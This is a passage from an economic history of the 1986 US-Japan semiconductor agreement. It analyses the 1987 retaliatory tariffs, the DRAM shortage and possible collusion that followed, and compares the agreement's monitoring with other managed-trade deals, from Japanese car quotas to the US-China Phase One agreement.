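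Industry also favored enforcement. GAO found chip makers and chip users almost unanimous that "a deal's a deal", whatever they thought of its terms. They feared that without a firm response, Japan would keep delaying or put up a "facade of compliance". They supported sanctions, but wanted them to fall on the companies that were selling below cost and to spare American chip users.

Lloyd Bentsen, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, thought that past American leniency had made retaliation necessary. At a hearing published in the committee's *Comparing Major Trade Bills* (1987), he said that "years of inaction" had given Japan every reason to expect that Washington would not insist on the agreement. He argued that the tariffs would have been unnecessary if Japan had known eight months earlier that the president would insist. He wanted the law to let presidents choose a penalty but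 give them much less freedom to do nothing.

Bentsen's argument is more convincing for dumping than for market access. MITI had some power over exporters, and an earlier threat might have led it to use that power sooner. But Irwin doubts that MITI could have made Japanese firms buy more foreign chips within a few months, and a threat would not have given it control over thousands of purchasing decisions.

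Critics of the agreement objected to enforcing it at all. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War* (1987) accepted that Japan had clearly broken its word but called the tariffs "no more than a sanction to enforce the cartel". It proposed that the United States give up both the agreement and the tariffs in return for lower Japanese barriers to American goods such as telecommunications equipment, beef and citrus fruit.

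The credibility argument partly answers this. If a government enforces only the agreements it still likes, its partners have reason to stall until it changes its mind. But the argument would also justify a penalty for any breach of any agreement, and it doesn't establish how strong the evidence of a breach must be. The administration had enough evidence to act on dumping, but on access it punished Japan for slow progress toward a goal that the two governments had not made public and had expected to take five years to reach.

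### Choosing the goods and the amount

The administration wanted tariffs that would hurt Japanese chip makers without raising prices for Americans. Its first list contained dozens of products, including disk drives, refrigerators and air conditioners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Plans Stiff Tariffs on Products From Japan*. Officials left out videocassette recorders because Japanese firms supplied most of the American market. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige expected competition from other makers of similar goods to keep Japanese companies from passing the tariff on to buyers.

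According to Bartl, the final list covered 16-bit laptop and desktop computers, televisions and displays with 18- to 20-inch screens, and rotary drills, grinders and sanders. Irwin explains that the list was aimed at the main chip makers, such as NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita, which also made finished electronics. American or other foreign suppliers offered close substitutes for everything except the laptops. Taxing the chips themselves would have been more direct, but it would have raised costs for the American computer makers that the administration was trying to protect.

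Reagan said in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987) that the tariffs would "offset losses" suffered by American chip makers. The industry claimed to have lost at least $160 million to $170 million in sales through dumping in third countries, somewhat more than the $135 million the administration attributed to that dumping. But a tariff on televisions does not compensate chip makers, because any duty goes to the Treasury and any extra sales go to rival television makers. The losses therefore served to set the size of the penalty. The Commerce Department had earlier suggested a penalty of $1 billion. Even the final $300 million was only about half of 1 percent of the American trade deficit with Japan, which was $58.6 billion in 1986.

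The tariffs also hurt some American companies. They exempted computers with Intel's simpler 8086 and 8088 processors but covered those with the newer 80286 and 80386, which IBM and Zenith imported. The US Customs Service then ruled that a circuit board with complete data-processing ability was a computer, not a part, so the 100 percent tariff also applied to such boards when American companies imported them. Commerce defended the ruling because Japanese firms could otherwise have avoided the tariff by shipping boards instead of finished machines. The Trade Representative's office opposed it, and the SIA joined the computer makers in asking for its reversal.

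The ruling stood, but importers got around it. Japanese companies removed enough chips from each board for it to count as a part, and the American buyers put the chips back. Toshiba moved some of its computer production to the United States. As with the price floors, companies could alter their products faster than officials could update the definitions.

The tariffs could also shift the problem to other countries. Raghavan reports that European Community ministers asked for plans to impose their own 100 percent duties on Japanese goods diverted from America to Europe, even though they considered the American tariffs inconsistent with the GATT.

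### Lifting the tariffs

Reagan had promised to remove the tariffs when there was "firm and continuing evidence" that the dumping in third countries had stopped and access to Japan's market had improved. His proclamation (1987) let the Trade Representative suspend or reduce the tariffs by publishing a notice, so the administration could reward progress quickly.

It used this flexibility on 8 June, at the start of an economic summit in Venice. In Reagan's *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade* (June 1987), he said that the release of $51 million was "strictly proportional" to progress. The figures in the statement bear this out. DRAMs accounted for 60 percent of the $135 million, or $81 million. Their prices in other countries had risen from 59 to 85 percent of fair value. Using Commerce's more exact starting figure of 59.4 percent, they had closed

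(85 − 59.4) / (100 − 59.4) = 63 percent

of the gap, and 63 percent of $81 million is $51 million. The timing was less mechanical. Irwin says that the administration eased the sanctions partly for diplomatic reasons.

The remaining $84 million followed in November. Reagan's *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade* (November 1987) reported that dumping in third countries had stopped for both DRAMs and EPROMs, and that American chip makers and users had recommended the release. Reagan threatened to restore the tariffs if the dumping resumed. He also told Congress that the case showed how well Section 301 already worked, and warned against any change that would force a president to retaliate when retaliation would do harm. Bentsen had used the same case to argue for limiting the president's discretion.

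The November statement also included Japan's assurance that it was not restricting chip production or supply. Japan gave this assurance after a year in which MITI's output cuts had helped raise prices abroad. Washington had wanted the higher prices, but it now also had to reassure American computer makers who could not get enough chips.

The administration released none of the $165 million for market access and never published a formula for releasing it. Suppose it had applied the June method, starting from a foreign share of 8.6 percent in late 1986 and aiming for 20 percent. By the third quarter of 1989 the share was 13.6 percent, which was 44 percent of the targeted increase, so the administration would have released $72 million. In 1987, however, the target was secret, which ruled out such a formula.

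The United States imposed the 1987 tariffs as a penalty for poor access to the Japanese market. It lifted them only with the 1991 agreement, in exchange for a public statement of the 20 percent goal, although the foreign share was still well below that level.

### Why one half worked better

The tariffs for dumping depended on pricing, which MITI could influence through its price reports and export licenses. Progress was visible within months, and Japan got part of these tariffs lifted before it had fully complied. The tariffs for access depended on the combined purchases of many companies, which MITI had less control over. Better performance did not get these tariffs lifted until the whole agreement came up for renegotiation.

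Chip demand recovered in 1987, which made the promise on prices much easier to keep, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tariffs. MITI had also tightened its licensing and begun its output cuts before the tariffs took effect, so the threat of sanctions deserves some of the credit that Reagan gave to the sanctions. Still, the tariffs probably helped keep the cuts in place, since Japanese firms followed MITI's directives more closely after the United States imposed them.

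On access, Bartl notes that the foreign share did not improve significantly until after the sanctions, and that most of the gain came in the last two years of the agreement. Such a delay is plausible, because a buyer may have to wait for a new product before it can use a different chip, but it also leaves time for many other causes. By Bartl's figures, one percentage point of the Japanese chip market was worth about $200 million in sales around 1990, so raising the foreign share from 13.4 to 20 percent would have transferred about $1.3 billion of sales to foreign firms. That is eight times the value of the goods under the access tariffs, so the tariffs alone were too small to make Japanese companies want to give up that much business. If these tariffs changed buyers' behavior, it was probably because Japan feared that more would follow, or because MITI wanted to end the dispute.

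### MITI's stronger hand

The tariffs helped MITI deal with Japanese chip makers, which had largely ignored its requests until early 1987. Irwin suggests they were reluctant partly because their trade association felt MITI had abandoned it in the negotiations. The retaliation showed the companies that the ministry's warnings had been serious. Irwin mentions reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased. GAO had said in April that sanctions might strengthen the ministry's influence.

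The tariffs applied to types of Japanese goods rather than to the companies that cheated, so a company that had obeyed MITI paid the same rate on its computers as one that had dumped chips in Hong Kong. Each maker could still gain by selling cheaply while its rivals held back. MITI's part was important because it had the companies' price reports and could turn the collective penalty into pressure on particular companies. After the sanctions, Japanese chip executives complained that the ministry was requiring production cuts of 50 percent.

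The Heritage Foundation considered this a danger, arguing that MITI was a center of resistance to imports and that more power over industry would help it block future attempts to open Japan's market. That fear proved at least partly wrong in the chip trade, because MITI later used its influence to press companies to buy foreign chips. But the critics were right that American enforcement relied on, and increased, the kind of government direction of industry that American officials had complained about in Japan.

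### The argument over further tariffs

The near-unanimity of 1987 did not last. When progress on access stalled, the SIA urged the Bush administration to name Japan a "priority" country under "Super 301", a provision of the 1988 trade act. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem had founded to represent large computer makers, called this "unnecessary and unwise". According to Irwin, the group hardly cared about the access promise as long as penalties for breaking it did not harm its members. Japan's electronics industry association threatened to propose that Japan withdraw from the agreement.

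In March 1992, the SIA warned that the new agreement was "at the threshold of failure". Its board decided to ask for sanctions only if Japan seemed likely to miss the target. Bartl, writing that year, thought new tariffs would hurt American electronics companies at least as much as Japanese ones. American computer makers still depended on Japanese parts. Japanese companies had learned in 1987 how to adapt their products to escape a tariff, and they now had more factories in the United States, where their employees gave them political support.

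The United States had also lost some of the advantages it had in 1987, when it had just spared Japanese chip makers heavy antidumping duties and Japan had no experience of American sanctions to suggest that it could withstand them. Tariffs on goods other than electronics would have done less harm to computer makers, but Bartl objected that American consumers would pay for them and that they would put little pressure on the Japanese companies that bought chips.

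These are good reasons to doubt that a second round of tariffs would have achieved much. They are weaker reasons to think that the threat of tariffs was useless, because MITI could not be sure that the US government would weigh the costs as Bartl did. Bartl also thought foreign firms were unlikely to reach 20 percent of the Japanese market by the end of 1992, but they reached it in the last quarter of that year without any new US tariffs.

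## What the price rules did to chip prices, profits and buyers

Japanese makers had mostly stopped dumping by the end of 1987, as the agreement was meant to ensure. It is less clear that this helped the American electronics industry. In 1988 American computer makers faced a severe shortage of DRAMs, Japanese chip makers earned large profits, and the American companies that had left the DRAM business did not return. The agreement helped the American firms still making memory chips more.

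### The price rise of 1988

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin. The SIA, defending the agreement in Tech Monitor during the shortage, said the industry's prices usually fell 25 percent a year. At that rate, a $2.20 chip would have cost $1.24 two years later, so buyers were paying almost three times the trend price. This somewhat overstates the problem, because prices fall more slowly late in a chip's life. But buyers without long-term contracts did worse than these figures suggest. Flamm reports that spot market prices roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988.

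The price floors did not set these prices directly, because American contract prices were above them from late 1987 to late 1989.

Irwin blames the shortage mainly on a surge in demand from computer makers, together with the output cuts MITI had requested. The SIA pointed out that shortages had also occurred in 1975, 1980 and 1984, before the agreement.

The output cuts of 1987 probably made this shortage worse, even though MITI had withdrawn them before prices peaked. Making fewer chips in 1987 also left manufacturers with less production experience in 1988. Flamm cites an industry rule of thumb that unit costs fall by 28 percent each time cumulative output doubles. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, cites a later estimate of about 20 percent. Toshiba had limited its 1987 output of one-megabit DRAMs to half of what it had planned.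 If that halved its cumulative output, its unit costs were between 25 and 39 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Its yields would also have been lower, reducing the number of chips its factories could produce when demand recovered.

Makers had also built too few factories. The SIA argued that ending the agreement would not add any chips to the supply, because the factories then in use had been built in 1985 and 1986, when makers were losing money. The timing partly supports this. According to Flamm, a new factory takes 12 to 18 months to open and another 6 to 12 months to reach mass production. A factory begun when the governments signed the agreement would have reached mass production between March 1988 and March 1989. The agreement therefore cannot explain a lack of factories at the start of 1988, but it may explain why the shortage lasted, because MITI gave makers guidance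 on investment as well as output, reportedly into 1988.

EPROMs had the same kind of price floors as DRAMs but no similar jump in price. Irwin's explanation is that Japanese firms had much less power over the price of EPROMs, because Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor had never stopped making them. Japanese firms made 82 percent of the world's 256K DRAMs in 1986, so the 32 percent cut in output that MITI requested for the spring of 1987 would have removed about 26 percent of world supply. They had only a quarter of the American EPROM market in 1985. If their share of the world market was similar, the 21 percent cut that MITI requested for EPROMs would have removed about 5 percent of world supply.

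The comparison between DRAMs and EPROMs suggests that price floors alone did not cause the jump in DRAM prices. It cannot separate the effect of the output cuts from that of demand, because the boom in computer sales may have raised demand for DRAMs more than for EPROMs.

### Whether the makers colluded

High prices in 1988 are weak evidence of collusion, because the makers were running close to full capacity and prices rise in any market when sellers cannot produce more. The makers' behavior in 1989 is more revealing. Demand weakened early that year, and makers with idle factories could have lowered their prices a long way before reaching the floors. Instead they cut production, and prices stayed above the floors for most of the year.

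Flamm uses Japanese press reports to trace the cuts. In July NEC scaled back its plans for one-megabit DRAMs. Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi each reported cuts of about 10 percent in September, and NEC announced a further cut in October. Flamm asked an executive in Tokyo why his company did not lower its prices to sell more. The executive replied that a rival would match any price cut, and the two companies would go on undercutting each other.

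That could be ordinary caution. When there are only a few sellers, each may decide on its own not to start a price war. Flamm's other evidence is more serious. Someone who had attended informal meetings of managers from the major companies' chip divisions told him that the managers discussed each company's output and capacity, and that every company had a printout with the same figures, broken down by product. According to this person, who last attended a meeting in 1990, no government officials were present.

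This account comes from a single anonymous witness, and Flamm had no data on the makers' actual profit margins. At the Brookings Institution's discussion of his paper, Richard Gilbert said there was no evidence of a cartel. He blamed the high prices on export restrictions that coincided with a boom in personal computers. His explanation fits 1988 better than 1989, when demand was weakening. Another participant, Nancy Rose, compared the chip makers to Japanese carmakers, who had found their export restraints so profitable that the restraints continued after they were due to expire. She thought the chip makers had also come to like high prices.

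In *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement*, Park (2009) tested for collusion by estimating production costs from the behavior of non-Japanese firms and using them to calculate Japanese margins on the one-megabit DRAM. The margins were far higher than they would have been if each firm had priced independently to gain experience, which suggests that the agreement helped the firms collude. Yet the average price was below marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip. Competing firms would have sold their early chips at an even greater loss to learn faster. The below-cost average is harder to reconcile with the large profits that analysts reported for 1988, unless it includes earlier years when the chip was still expensive to make.

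Before the agreement, Japanese makers had struggled to restrain output on their own. When the price of the new 64K DRAM plunged in September 1981, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu each said they would stop increasing production. Oki and Mitsubishi announced increases later that year, and the restraint broke down. Flamm found that later cuts, up to 1986, held only after politicians or officials stepped in to calm a trade dispute.

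To restrain output, a cartel needs figures on each member's production and a way to discourage cheating, much as a monitored trade agreement does. The 1986 agreement led MITI to collect such figures and gave the chipmakers several years of practice in cutting output together. Flamm does not say where the printouts came from, so there is no proof that the companies used MITI's data. But he concludes that the agreement was at least a catalyst for their cooperation, and the evidence from 1989 supports him.

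### Who gained and who lost

Irwin cites an estimate by market analysts that Japanese makers' total profit on one-megabit DRAMs was $1.2 billion in 1988 alone. That includes any profit the computer boom would have brought them without an agreement.

The effect of the agreement itself is harder to estimate. Irwin reports a rough calculation from Hufbauer and Elliott's *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States* (1994), which also puts the loss to American chip buyers at $1.2 billion. This is a different quantity, made up of the extra amount buyers paid for chips and the value of the purchases they gave up. American chip makers gained $260 million of it and foreign makers $835 million. No seller gained the remaining $105 million.

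The agreement also added about 2,300 jobs at American chip makers, each costing buyers roughly $520,000. That may overstate the benefit, since another rough calculation that Irwin cites, by the economist Arthur Denzau, suggests that computer manufacturers lost one job for every job kept in DRAM production.

Subtracting the American chip makers' gain from the buyers' loss leaves a net loss to the United States of $940 million, or 78 percent of what buyers lost. For all American import restrictions in 1990, Hufbauer and Elliott put the buyers' loss at about $70 billion and the net national loss at $11 billion, or 16 percent. The shares differ because most of what protection costs buyers usually stays in the country, as Treasury revenue or domestic producers' profit. A price floor raises no revenue for the Treasury. Exporters keep the higher price, and in this case most of them were Japanese.

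This helps explain why the floors were easier to enforce than an equivalent tariff would have been to negotiate. A Japanese maker that obeyed its floor lost some sales but earned more on each chip, whereas under an antidumping duty the US government would have collected the difference. The SIA presented the floors as better than duties of up to 188 percent, which it said would have driven computer manufacturing abroad. But buyers pay the same under a floor as under a duty that raises the price by the same amount.

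The rough calculation may also understate the damage, because in it sellers gain almost everything buyers lose. Flamm simulated a much more wasteful case. In his model, 14 identical firms build factories for one-megabit DRAMs and then either compete or form a cartel for the chip's five-year life. The cartel raises the final price from $3.77 to $9.37. Buyers around the world lose $31.5 billion, but the firms gain only $4.5 billion, because they leave expensive factories partly idle and learn more slowly. Flamm regards the buyers' loss as an upper bound, since he assumed that every producer joined the cartel.

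Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, similarly argued that the price floors forced firms to reduce capacity, raised world prices and turned the market into a cartel. His argument rests on the learning curve, the fall in a chip's production cost as a firm makes more of it. A firm that cannot sell a new chip below its current cost sells fewer at first and learns more slowly, so a large factory is a worse investment. Baldwin thought the original dumping had probably not been predatory, so the floors restricted competition without preventing any abuse. But he also thought the Japanese market probably was closed and that this significantly harmed foreign producers.

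The floors also did not apply in Japan, which gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over their American rivals. Flamm found substantial gaps between what large buyers paid in Japan and in other countries throughout 1988 and into 1989. Irwin adds that long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed while American prices soared. Since American prices were then well above the floors, the floors cannot have caused this gap directly. Irwin argues that chip makers who had to ration their supply probably favored customers with whom they had long-standing ties. The gap still worked against the agreement's aim of helping American industry, because several of the Japanese chip makers also made computers.

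### The case for the floors

The higher prices greatly helped the two American merchant firms still making DRAMs. The economist Laura Tyson cited analysts' estimates that DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Some of these gains came from the boom in demand, but American chip makers' share prices had also risen unusually on several key announcements about the agreement in 1986 and 1987, which indicates that investors expected it to help.

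Some defenders of the agreement blamed the shortage on the dumping that came before it. David Yoffie, a Harvard Business School professor who joined Intel's board in 1989, argued that foreign firms could use low prices to drive domestic producers out of business and then raise prices, because the expense of restarting DRAM production would keep new competitors from appearing quickly. On this argument, the government acted too late for DRAMs but in time for EPROMs. The EPROM market offers some support for this view, since American producers stayed in it and buyers did not face a similar price jump.

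But the evidence that Japanese firms planned this is weak. According to Flamm, Micron set off the fall in 64K DRAM prices with a sharp price cut in October 1984. In a notorious memo, Hitachi's American subsidiary told its distributors to undercut every rival's EPROM price by 10 percent. The targets named in the memo included the Japanese firm Fujitsu as well as Intel and AMD, so Hitachi was competing fiercely but apparently not as part of a Japanese plan.

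Analysts associated with the SIA also pointed out that Japanese firms began to restrict DRAM output in 1985, before the agreement, as American firms were leaving the business. They took this as a sign that the Japanese firms were starting to profit from predatory pricing. Flamm answers that the cuts had a political cause. On 17 July 1985, a senior politician in Japan's ruling party urged chip makers to limit their exports, and within a week Hitachi announced a 30 percent cut. Most of the American companies that left the DRAM business did so after these events.

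Yoffie's warning could still partly hold without a plot, because buyers depend more on the remaining firms when domestic producers leave a market for any reason. The price floors may have helped keep the American EPROM makers in business, but those firms already had most of their home market, and none of this evidence shows that they would otherwise have left.

### Korean firms enter and American firms stay out

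High prices also attracted competitors whom neither government was monitoring. Irwin and Bown both say the restrictions on Japanese sales helped South Korean firms, chiefly Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Flamm's production figures for the one-megabit DRAM show that the Japanese share fell quickly.

| Year | Japanese firms | American firms | European firms | Korean firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 99% | 1% | – | – |
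| 1987 | 88% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 1988 | 70% | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| 1989 | 60% | 21% | 5% | 15% |

The Korean industry predated the agreement. Korean firms made 4 percent of the world's 64K DRAMs in 1985 and 10 percent in 1986. The Japanese share of a new chip also usually fell as other producers caught up. But Park infers that the agreement may have helped late entrants from outside Japan expand quickly and compete in developing the next generation of chips. By the early 1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM producer.

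In April 1992 Micron accused Korean firms of dumping. The Korean government and industry proposed an agreement modeled on the one with Japan, with monitoring of export prices and measurable increases in purchases of American chips. Micron opposed it, and the Commerce Department did not pursue it. When Commerce calculated the final dumping margins from Korean cost data, Samsung's fell from 87.40 percent to 0.74 percent.

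The growing American share in the table does not mean that the firms that had quit making DRAMs had started again. Texas Instruments and Micron had never stopped. Motorola sold one-megabit DRAMs made largely from Toshiba's dies, and Intel sold Samsung's chips under its own name, so counting chips by brand would overstate American production.

The most serious attempt to return to making memory chips in the U.S. was U.S. Memories, a joint venture that chip and computer companies announced in June 1989. Its first backers, including Intel, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment, each put in $50,000 and promised to buy a percentage of the output equal to half their stake in the company, so a firm owning 5 percent would buy 2.5 percent of the chips. Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to future purchases, and the venture collapsed in January 1990.

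Flamm describes two difficulties that U.S. Memories faced. Every chip buyer would gain from a new competitor, even without investing in it, so each had a reason to let the others invest. A new producer might also break up a cartel and end the high prices that had made entry look profitable. It would then lose money if its costs were higher than the Japanese firms'.

Staying out of DRAMs was probably sensible for most American chip makers. Growth in the memory market slowed from almost 15 percent a year in 1984–88 to about 7 percent in 1988–92. Sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year in the later period. Those chips also earned higher profits and faced less direct competition. The price floors helped the firms that stayed in DRAMs but did not make the business attractive enough to bring the others back.

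### How the computer makers ended the floors

American chip buyers had complained about the price floors since 1986, but had no organization to press their case. The American Electronics Association included chip makers as well as chip users, and a trade body for makers of computers and business equipment had Japanese members. In July 1988 Tandem, a computer maker, told the American Electronics Association's board that there was an "urgent need" to change the agreement, but the board did little.

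The price rise gave buyers a stronger reason to organize, and in early 1989 some of them formed the Computer Systems Policy Project. Its founders invited other large computer makers to join for a $50,000 fee and told them that the semiconductor agreement would be the group's "first project". Nine companies became charter members, including Apple, Compaq and Sun. The group copied methods that had worked for the SIA by having chief executives lobby in person and present a position the whole industry agreed on. Two of the founders, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, were in an unusual position because, as Bown notes, the SIA had admitted companies like them in 1982.

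The SIA wanted to keep the agreement as it was, while the computer makers wanted to end it, or at least its price rules. The US Trade Representative's office could no longer treat the SIA's wishes as those of the whole electronics industry, and it told the two groups to settle their differences rather than choosing between them. In their joint proposal of October 1990, the SIA gave up the price floors and the computer makers supported another attempt to reach the 20 percent share of the Japanese market. This way the SIA avoided public opposition from a larger high-technology industry just as the agreement came up for renewal.

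The computer makers had organized in response to prices that the floors were not setting. They had a better case by the time of the joint proposal, because the floors were again holding up the prices of some chips. From 1990 the American price of 256K DRAMs fell below the floors, which apparently shut some Japanese chips out of the market. Prices for one-megabit DRAMs stayed close to the floors until mid-1991.

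The price floors thus lost support in the United States even though the Commerce Department could still check the chipmakers' costs. When demand was weak, the better the chipmakers complied, the more American computer companies paid for chips. The promise of access to Japan's market survived the same bargain largely because American chip buyers did not have to pay for it.

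## How other managed-trade agreements were monitored

The 1986 agreement called for officials to compare prices with costs and to track foreign firms' share of many private purchases. Most American managed-trade deals of the period were simpler and limited the number of cars or tons of steel that crossed a border. A natural hypothesis is that counting units at a border is easier than checking prices against costs, and that the hardest task is establishing how far a market share reflects a government's efforts. The table covers five cases, with steel on two rows because the United States tried two systems.

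| Arrangement | What officials counted | Who counted | Could the other side check? | How firms adapted | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cars, from 1981 | Cars shipped to the United States | MITI, maker by maker | Yes, from US import records | Dearer models; factories in America | Yes |
| Steel trigger prices, 1978–82 | Import prices against Japanese costs | US officials, using Japanese cost data | Partly, because importers could falsify invoices | False declarations; European sales below cost | Partly |
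| Steel restraints, from 1984 | Tons, derived from a share of the US market | Exporting governments | Yes, through certificates at US customs | Supplies from countries without limits | Largely, by 1989 |
| Machine tools, from 1987 | Machines, by type | Japan and Taiwan | Yes, from US import records | Factories in America | Largely, by the countries that signed |
| European minimum prices for DRAMs, 1990–95 | Prices against a minimum | The makers and the European Commission | The Commission could; outsiders could not | Chip factories in Europe | Unclear, because price reports were confidential |
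| US–China Phase One, 2020–21 | Dollar value of purchases | Both countries' statistical agencies | Yes, and so could anyone else | Chinese buyers used other suppliers | No, 57 to 60 percent |

### Cars

Japan's limit on car exports was the easiest of these arrangements to check, although its legal basis was weak. In December 1980 the USITC found that imports were not a substantial cause of serious injury to American car makers, so it was doubtful whether American negotiators had the authority to ask for a limit. Matsushita (1987), in *A Japanese View of United States Trade Laws*, writes that the negotiators instead "explained" the industry's troubles and expected Japan to act. MITI then told each maker how many cars it could ship. The total for the first year, which began in April 1981, was 1.68 million cars.

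MITI also warned the makers that if they exceeded their export limits, it would immediately make export licenses compulsory. The warning was partly aimed at American courts, where companies that agreed among themselves to limit exports could face private antitrust suits for triple damages. Japan asked the US attorney general about the scheme, and he advised in May 1981 that it would be valid. The legal precaution also made monitoring simpler because each company had its own limit, unlike under the 20 percent target for chips, so MITI knew which company was responsible for any excess.

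Every car also passed through American customs, so the two governments had independent counts, and neither needed to know what a car cost to make. The carmakers kept to their limits.

Japanese carmakers also moved toward larger and better-equipped cars, and later launched luxury brands such as Acura and Lexus. When a quota limits how many cars a maker can sell, it earns most by selling the models with the highest profit per car. A quota also makes expensive models relatively more attractive to buyers. *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare* (Latham 1996), a critique of managed trade written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites estimates that the quota added about $2,000 to the price of an imported car. That would raise the price of a $6,000 car by a third, but the price of a $12,000 car by only a sixth. Because the mix of cars changed, some of the $2,000 may reflect better cars rather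 than a higher price for the same car.

MITI's count did not show this change because a basic hatchback and a luxury sedan each counted as one car. If the average value of a car rose from $6,000 to $9,000, exports of 1.68 million cars would bring in about $15 billion instead of $10 billion without exceeding the limit.

The makers also built cars in America, where the limit did not apply. Latham reports that by 1994 seven Japanese-owned factories there were producing 2.1 million cars a year, more than the original quota. This was good for Americans who wanted the jobs, but it did little to protect the established American companies from competition.

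### Steel and machine tools

The United States tried price monitoring for steel before it turned to quantities. Under the trigger price mechanism, which Matsushita dates from 1978 to 1982, American officials estimated the production costs of Japanese steelmakers, which they considered the world's most efficient. They added freight and published the resulting minimum prices every quarter. Steel priced below the minimum could still enter the country, but it could trigger a fast antidumping investigation without a complaint from any company.

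This was much less work than setting a separate floor for each exporter, as Commerce later did for chips, because customs officers only had to compare an invoice with a public list. But the list measured dumping accurately only for a producer with Japanese costs. If the trigger price was $300 a ton, a European steelmaker with costs of $350 could sell at that price, losing $50 on every ton, and stay within the rules.

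Exchange rates caused another problem, because officials had to convert Japanese costs into dollars. A cost of ¥72,000 a ton is $300 when a dollar buys ¥240, and $360 when it buys ¥200. That change could raise the minimum price for every country's steel by a fifth, even if no steelmaker's costs had changed in its own currency.

Officials also could not be sure that the declared price was the real one. In 1982 the American subsidiary of the trading company Mitsui pleaded guilty to making false customs declarations about steel sold below the trigger prices. The system relied on American steelmakers not to file their own antidumping cases. The government suspended it for part of 1980, after U.S. Steel filed complaints against European producers, and abandoned it in 1982 after a larger wave of complaints.

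The restraints of 1984 replaced the price list with limits on quantity. Japan agreed to limit its steel to 5.8 percent of the American market for five years, as part of a plan to hold all foreign steel, except semifinished products, to 18.5 percent. Matsushita doubts that anyone could justify the 18.5 percent with data, an objection critics also made to the 20 percent target for chips. As with the trigger prices, the deal depended on American companies holding back, and it would continue only if nobody took legal action under US trade or antitrust laws.

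The Japanese government issued an export certificate for each shipment, and US customs could refuse steel that arrived without one. American officials could therefore discover a breach without waiting for annual statistics. An earlier steel restraint had lacked this protection. In 1974 an American appeals court ruled that the president could negotiate such a deal without a finding of injury, but that the government could not restrict imports if the foreign side broke its promise. The Steel Import Stabilization Act of 1984 gave the government that power.

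Certificates were issued for tons, so officials had to convert Japan's market share into a tonnage using a forecast of American demand. If they expected demand of 100 million tons, Japan's 5.8 percent share came to 5.8 million tons. If demand turned out to be only 90 million, the same shipments were 6.4 percent of the market, even though they all had valid certificates. Officials could correct this arithmetical error by revising the forecast and adjusting later certificates, without judging how hard Japan was trying.

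Counting exports works only if the count covers every exporter. In 1983 Japan asked its specialty steel exporters to form an association and limit their shipments through it, but some did not want to join. The government then made export approval compulsory. It preferred to leave the work to associations because supervising exports directly took staff, and Matsushita thought the government would probably struggle to find enough staff if it had to control several large industries at once.

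Imports fell from about 26 percent of the American steel market in 1984 to about 18 percent in 1989. The restraints explain only part of the drop, because the dollar fell sharply after 1985 and made foreign steel more expensive. Buyers could also buy from countries that had no limit, or import goods made of steel instead of steel.

In 1986 the United States sought to limit machine-tool imports through agreements with some countries and threats to others. American manufacturers had asked for protection on national security grounds, and the Reagan administration sought agreements with Japan, Taiwan, West Germany and Switzerland. Japan and Taiwan agreed that December to limit exports of certain types of machine for five years. West Germany and Switzerland refused, so Washington told them what levels of imports it expected and threatened to act alone if imports went higher.

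American officials could count German lathes as easily as Japanese ones. But the German government, unlike the Japanese, had not agreed to limit shipments, so the United States had only its own expectation of how many machines Germany would send and would have had to stop any excess itself. Limits on the countries that signed also gave the others a chance to sell more. Companies from the signatory countries could avoid the limits by making machines in the United States, as Okuma and other Japanese companies began to do.

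### Minimum prices for memory chips in Europe

Japanese DRAM makers also promised the European Community that they would keep to minimum prices. The European Commission accepted their undertakings in *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 165/90 of 23 January 1990* (1990), which also imposed a provisional duty on other Japanese DRAMs. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 25 January and took effect the next day, so the deal dates from 1990. Accounts that give 1989 are probably referring to the negotiations.

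The promises came from the companies rather than the Japanese government, so they did not depend on MITI's ability to persuade the companies. In July 1990 the Council of the European Communities made the duty definitive but exempted imports covered by the undertakings. As with the American price floors, the exporters had good reason to cooperate, because they kept the extra revenue that a duty would have taken.

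The European undertakings on EPROMs followed more than a year later. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 11 March 1991 accepting undertakings offered by certain exporters* (1991) covered seven companies, all of which except Sharp had also signed the American EPROM agreement. According to CORDIS's *Undertakings of exporters related to Japanese EPROMs*, the Commission was to set a reference price every quarter from constructed values. If a company broke its undertaking, the Commission could impose a provisional duty at once.

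Europe adopted quarterly, cost-based prices for EPROMs five months before the United States dropped them. The Commission had announced the case almost four years earlier, in April 1987, long enough for a memory chip to go from new to nearly obsolete. The system avoided the legal problems that MITI's monitoring of export prices had faced at the GATT, because the importing side was protecting its own market.

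It is hard to say how much the minimum prices achieved, because the makers' reports were confidential. They did affect where companies built factories. The Community had decided in 1989 that a chip comes from the country where its maker processes the wafer, so Japanese firms could not avoid the rules by shipping dies from Japan and assembling them in Europe. Fujitsu and others built wafer plants in Europe instead.

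Korean firms reached a similar settlement in Europe but not in the United States. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1993 accepting undertakings offered by three producers* (1993) ended the European case against Korea's DRAM makers. A Korean offer to the United States that year, modeled on the 1986 agreement, failed because Micron preferred duties. Commerce and US customs therefore did the checking instead of a foreign ministry. But Micron gave up a minimum price for a final duty of under 1 percent on Samsung, its main Korean rival.

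### Purchase targets with China

The Phase One agreement, which the United States and China signed on 15 January 2020, set minimum purchases instead of a limit on exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), China promised that its purchases of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 would exceed 2017 levels by at least $200 billion in total. The increase was to include $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

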